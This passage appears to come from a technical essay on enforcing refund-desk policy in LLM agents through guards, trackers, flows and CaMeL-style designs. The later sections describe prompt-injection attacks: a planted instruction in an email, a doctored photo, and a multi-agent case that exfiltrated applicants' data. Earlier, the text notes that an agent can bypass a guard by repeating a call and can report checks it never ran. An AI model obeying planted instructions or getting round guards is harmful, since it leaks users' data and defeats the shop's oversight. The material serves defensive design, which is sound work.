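The rule that no refund over $200 is paid without the manager's approval is an invariant, a condition that always holds. It holds whatever the model outputs, because the model can't set `amount` or `approved`. If the model misjudges the complaint, the case may move from route 4 to route 2 or end in a refusal, but it still can't skip the approval. If the model picks the wrong order, the case may move to route 1 or 3, but the refund is then for that cheaper order. Even a model that answered at random couldn't break the rule, though it would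 turn away honest customers and refund the wrong items.

The proof fails if a fact can change after the flow has checked it. Suppose a customer has reached the consent question for the $15 phone case and then writes, "Sorry, I meant A173." If the program loads the new order but stays at `ask_consent`, the amount becomes $240 and nobody has asked the manager. An old approval could also carry over to a more expensive order. So whenever the order changes, the flow must clear `approved` and go back to `load_order`. The shop can also repeat the comparison inside the refund tool, just before it sends the money.

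Three other conditions matter:

- **The flow is the only route to the money.** A staff console, a script for bulk refunds or a voucher tool could each pay a customer $240 without running the flow. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gives the similar example of a rule against sending messages, which works only if its author has found every way to send one, including those buried deep in the system.
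- **The records are true.** The amount must come from the order record, and only the approval system may write to `approved`. Even then, the invariant promises a recorded approval. It can't show that the manager read the request before clicking.
- **The code matches the policy.** If the shop meant the $200 limit to cover everything a customer returns in one day, the invariant holds but protects the wrong thing.

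The same conditions apply to guards. Palumbo and colleagues state them for FORGE, which must intercept each action before it takes effect and needs facts that accurately describe what happened. If the written policy permits something unsafe, their guarantee doesn't cover it.

### What guards and trackers can promise

The designs differ in what they guarantee about a single run:

| Design | Guarantee | Main conditions |
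|---|---|---|
| Procedure in the prompt | None | |
| Tracker | The trace reveals departures from the stored procedure | The stored procedure and position are right |
| Guard | A protected action runs only if its conditions hold | The guard covers every route to the action, and its records are true |
| Flow | Steps run only in an order that the code allows | The flow is the only route to the actions, and its records are true |

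Yu and colleagues prove two results about their banking tracker. If the agent follows the compiled program and reports its checks truthfully, it reaches the requested action exactly when the rules permit it. If the agent acts out of turn or reports a result without evidence, the tracker doesn't stop it, but the violation shows in the trace. The second result is more useful because the shop can't count on the good behaviour that the first assumes, and a program can search the traces for violations.

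For a guard, the question is whether it runs early enough. Kang and colleagues answer this with a theorem in the appendix to PolicyGuide. They call a partial run valid if it can still continue into a complete run that follows the procedure. If $L$ is the set of complete compliant runs, the valid partial runs are

$$P = \{\tau : \tau\rho \in L \text{ for some continuation } \rho\}$$

A first deviation is a valid partial run $\tau$ together with an agent action $e$ that makes it invalid, so $\tau$ is in $P$ but $\tau e$ isn't. The action can be a message as well as a tool call. Let $D$ be the set of first deviations that could occur, and $C$ the set of those that the check runs in time to catch. Suppose also that the check is ideal, meaning that it never misjudges an action, and binding, meaning that an action it rejects can't take effect. Then it keeps every run valid if and only if

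$$C = D$$

The proof starts from the fact that every run begins valid. If the check covers every first deviation, it blocks any agent action that would make the run invalid, so the run stays valid. If the check misses one, some run can reach that point, the action takes effect, and nothing later can make the run valid again.

A guard that runs only before mutating actions therefore guarantees that the agent follows the whole procedure only if the first deviation is always a mutating action. The consent step in the refund procedure can break this condition. Suppose the photo of the crackling headphones has passed its check, and the agent writes "You'll get $240 in store credit. Is that all right?" before asking the manager. The customer agrees, and the manager then says no. The agent never calls the refund tool, so the guard never runs, but the shop has made an offer and withdrawn it.

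If the manager approves instead, the guard finds both an approval and a consent and allows the refund, although they came in the wrong order. The shop could make the guard require a consent newer than the approval. The agent would then have to ask for consent again, but the premature offer would still have gone out.

Preventing the offer itself would require checking every message before the customer sees it, and that check would be imperfect because it would have to interpret language. The flow avoids this problem because code sends the consent question, and only after the approval. The shop loses this protection if it lets a model add its own remarks to the conversation.

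PolicyGuide doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. Its verifier is a model that can misjudge a step and doesn't run before every agent action, and the agent can override a block by repeating the call. Its test scores therefore measure a reduction in risk.

### Steps that must eventually happen

A guard can stop a refund that comes too early, but it can't make the agent send a receipt. More generally, Schneider proved that a monitor that can only watch a program and halt it can enforce only safety properties, which say that something bad never happens. A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite step, and the monitor can halt the program just before that step.

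No single step breaks the rule "Every refund is followed by a receipt." After the payment, the receipt may still be coming, and if the agent does nothing more, the monitor has nothing to block. Requirements that something must eventually happen are called liveness properties. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid a seller for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

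Adding a deadline doesn't solve the problem. A rule that requires a receipt within an hour is broken at a definite moment if no receipt is sent, but halting the agent before then doesn't prevent the violation, because time keeps passing.

*More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) shows that a monitor can enforce some of these duties if it can insert missing actions and receives a signal when the program is about to stop or has been idle too long. At the refund desk, code could send the receipt itself when the agent closes the case or has been silent for ten minutes. But a monitor can't insert an action that only somebody else can take, such as signing a document with another person's private key. Likewise, code can't supply the customer's consent or the manager's decision, though it can remind the manager and eventually pass the request to somebody else.

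A flow runs the steps itself, so after `issue_refund` it emails a receipt. The customer will get the receipt as long as the program keeps running, or resumes after a crash, and the email system works.

Because a flow is a program with a limited number of steps, software can also check such duties on every path before the flow runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, do this for programs that an agent writes. They turn each program into a finite-state machine and give it to a model checker, a tool that examines all the paths. For the refund flow, the receipt rule would be

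$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{refund} \Rightarrow \mathbf{AF}\ \text{receipt})$$

where **AG** means "at every point on every path" and **AF** means "eventually, on every path".

The researchers tested this on a plan for handling a security alert and seven unsafe variants of it. In one variant, the agent opened a ticket and never resolved it. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a system that checked each call separately caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that are hard to express as checks on single calls, so the gap would probably be smaller for a typical policy.

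The paper's approval rule is also weaker than its description. It requires the plan to request approval before isolating a computer, but not to check whether approval was given. The paper's example of a safe plan requests approval and isolates the computer on the next line. Unless the approval tool itself halts the plan after a refusal, the same rule would accept a refund program that asked the manager for approval and issued the refund even if the manager refused.

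### How many errors remain

These proofs don't rule out the model misreading a customer's message. If the code is correct and each judgement or step is 99% accurate, the compounding formula gives errors in about 39 of 1,000 cases for the flow, which has four judgements, and about 96 for an agent that takes ten steps.

The errors also differ in kind. The agent's 96 cases could include a $900 refund that no manager approved, while the flow's 39 can't. But the flow's code still acts on any wrong value the model records. If the model records "no fault" for the crackling headphones, the code compares 41 days with 30 and refuses the refund. An agent that made the same mistake might correct it when the customer mentioned the crackle again, but a flow can do so only if somebody has built in a way to change the value.

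The 96% figure assumes independent mistakes, but dependence between them would change it little. If each of the four judgements is right 99% of the time overall, 4% of cases go wrong when no case contains more than one mistake, and 1% when all four mistakes always fall on the same cases. The flow therefore gets between 96% and 99% of cases right. For the agent's ten steps, the range is 90% to 99%, but the agent may not keep its 99% accuracy throughout a run, because earlier errors in its context can cause new ones.

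Independence matters much more if the shop uses a second model to check the first model's answer. If each model independently misreads one complaint in 100 and the shop sends disagreements to staff, both make the same mistake at most once in 10,000 complaints. If both misread the same complaints in the same way, the second check catches nothing and the error rate stays at one in 100. Two copies of the same model are likely to share many of their mistakes. Asking the customer "So the headphones crackle. Is that right?" provides new information.

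Changing the model can also affect all four judgements at once. If the accuracy of each fell to 95%, the flow would handle only 81% of cases correctly, even though its code had not changed.

### Misread input, wrong rules and missing rules

When the code runs as written and the customer still gets the wrong result, the cause is one of three gaps:

| Gap | At the refund desk | Who is affected | Repair |
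|---|---|---|---|
| Misread input | The model records "no fault" for the crackling headphones | Customers whose wording the model misreads | Ask a clearer question, confirm the answer or use a better model |
| Wrong rule | The code refuses every order over 30 days old, faulty or not | Every customer to whom the rule applies | Correct the code and rerun the tests |
| Missing rule | The customer has closed the card account since buying the item | Everybody in that situation | The policy's owner decides what should happen |

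A better model at the refund desk directly reduces only the first gap. It may also help someone draft or review the rules, but once a wrong rule is in the code, a more accurate model can't make up for it.

Models often write wrong rules when they do the translation. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a model turn airline and retail policies into guards, and found structural defects in 37% of the draft airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. One rule was meant to make the agent identify the customer first, but it blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two tools for identifying customers, so no conversation could get past the start. Another rule required the customer's confirmation for eight tools that only read data, such as one for checking a flight's status.

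An ordinary program found these defects by comparing the rules with the tools' definitions. Such a check can't find a rule that is well formed but wrong. During development, one rule blocked 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs that had completed their tasks. The researchers found it by replaying recorded conversations through the rules, without calling a model. A shop with records of correctly handled refunds could run the same test before switching on a guard.

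On the airline tasks, the corrected rules cut the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. The number of permitted calls fell only slightly, from 119 to 113.

A reviewer can also miss an error because the wrong rule resembles the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested a check that translates the finished rules back into English and compares them with the source. The check found 26 of 31 errors. In the five it missed, the rule had lost a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording. Similarly, "Refuse if the order is over 30 days old" is close to step 4 of the refund procedure but omits "and the item is not faulty". A test case with faulty headphones ordered 41 days ago would expose the error.

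When a policy has no rule for a case, the outcome depends on a default. In FORGE, rules can allow or deny an action, and the company chooses what happens when none applies. The refund guard ends with `return allow()`, so a refund that nobody anticipated goes through unless one of the six checks happens to block it. The shop could instead list the conditions for allowing a refund and block everything else. At first, that would send more valid requests to staff.

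Neither default helps with the closed card account, because the order passes every check. It has an owner, a price and a payment method, so the code sends the money to an account the customer can no longer use. An experienced clerk who heard about the closed account would stop, and an agent might too. With a flow, the shop has to learn of such cases from returned payments and complaints, and give the model a way to report a relevant fact that fits no slot.

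### Text written to mislead the model

The 99% figure applies to ordinary customers. Someone trying to cheat can try different wordings until one works. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that 99% is a failing grade in security because attackers look for the remaining 1%.

Such text can't add steps to a flow, because the shop set the steps before the model read the text, but it can still supply a false value. A doctored photo might persuade the model that an item is faulty, and the flow would then follow the branch for faulty items. At worst, the customer gets an undeserved refund of up to $200 on a real order, or persuades a manager to approve a larger refund.

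Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025), the system that CaMeLoT extends, applies the same principle to tasks for which nobody has written a flow. Despite the similar name, it has no connection with Rasa's CALM. It works like this:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but no emails, web pages or other outside text, and writes a short program for the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. The privileged model doesn't see the values they return.
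3. When the program needs a fact from outside text, it calls a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these labels against a security policy before each tool call.

In Willison's example, a user asks the system to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's other messages, nothing happens, because the program has no forwarding step. The email could still trick the quarantined model into returning an attacker's address. In Willison's earlier two-model design, proposed in 2023, the reminder would then have gone to the attacker. In CaMeL, the address is labeled as coming from an untrusted email, so the policy can block the reminder or ask the user.

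According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), outside text can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one. The refund flow guarantees the same thing but trusts its user less. CaMeL trusts the user's request enough to build a program from it. A refund customer is a stranger asking for money, so the shop has to write the program itself and treat everything the customer sends as data.

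### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

According to Yu, Kim and Choi, CaMeL's own evaluation reported 77% of tasks completed in its main configuration, compared with 84% without the defence. The loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations. Later tests by other researchers mostly found large losses. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test on industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average over five models, and by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

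Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the security policies, so blocked calls can't explain the loss. Most failures occurred because the model committed to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can take an extra step when it reads an unexpected result, but a CaMeL program can only follow branches that the model anticipated. In several runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period instead. The program then used that data, much as the refund flow acts on a misread complaint.

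Security policies can reduce the number of tasks a system completes even further. In a test reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks with its policies switched on. The paper describes the restrictions as so strict that many tasks became impossible. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. These tests used different models and settings, so they don't give a single figure for how many tasks are lost.

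Users also have to write and maintain the policies. Willison quotes CaMeL's developers as saying this is partly why prompt injection is not fully solved. They warn that people who see too many approval requests may start agreeing to everything.

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. The first two agents treated the database text as data, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted, wrote a program that followed the planted instruction, and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

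To fix this, the researchers send instructions and data through separate channels, so the receiving agent writes its program without seeing the data. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with the two channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn against relying on this. Participants in a large public competition found successful attacks against every frontier model tested.

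The refund desk has the same weak point where the flow passes an unusual request to an agent. If the flow pastes the customer's message into the agent's instructions, the agent may mistake it for instructions from the shop. The flow should instead pass the message as labelled data and keep the guard on the refund tool. The label makes this mistake less likely, but only the guard can stop the agent from issuing a $240 refund that no manager has approved.
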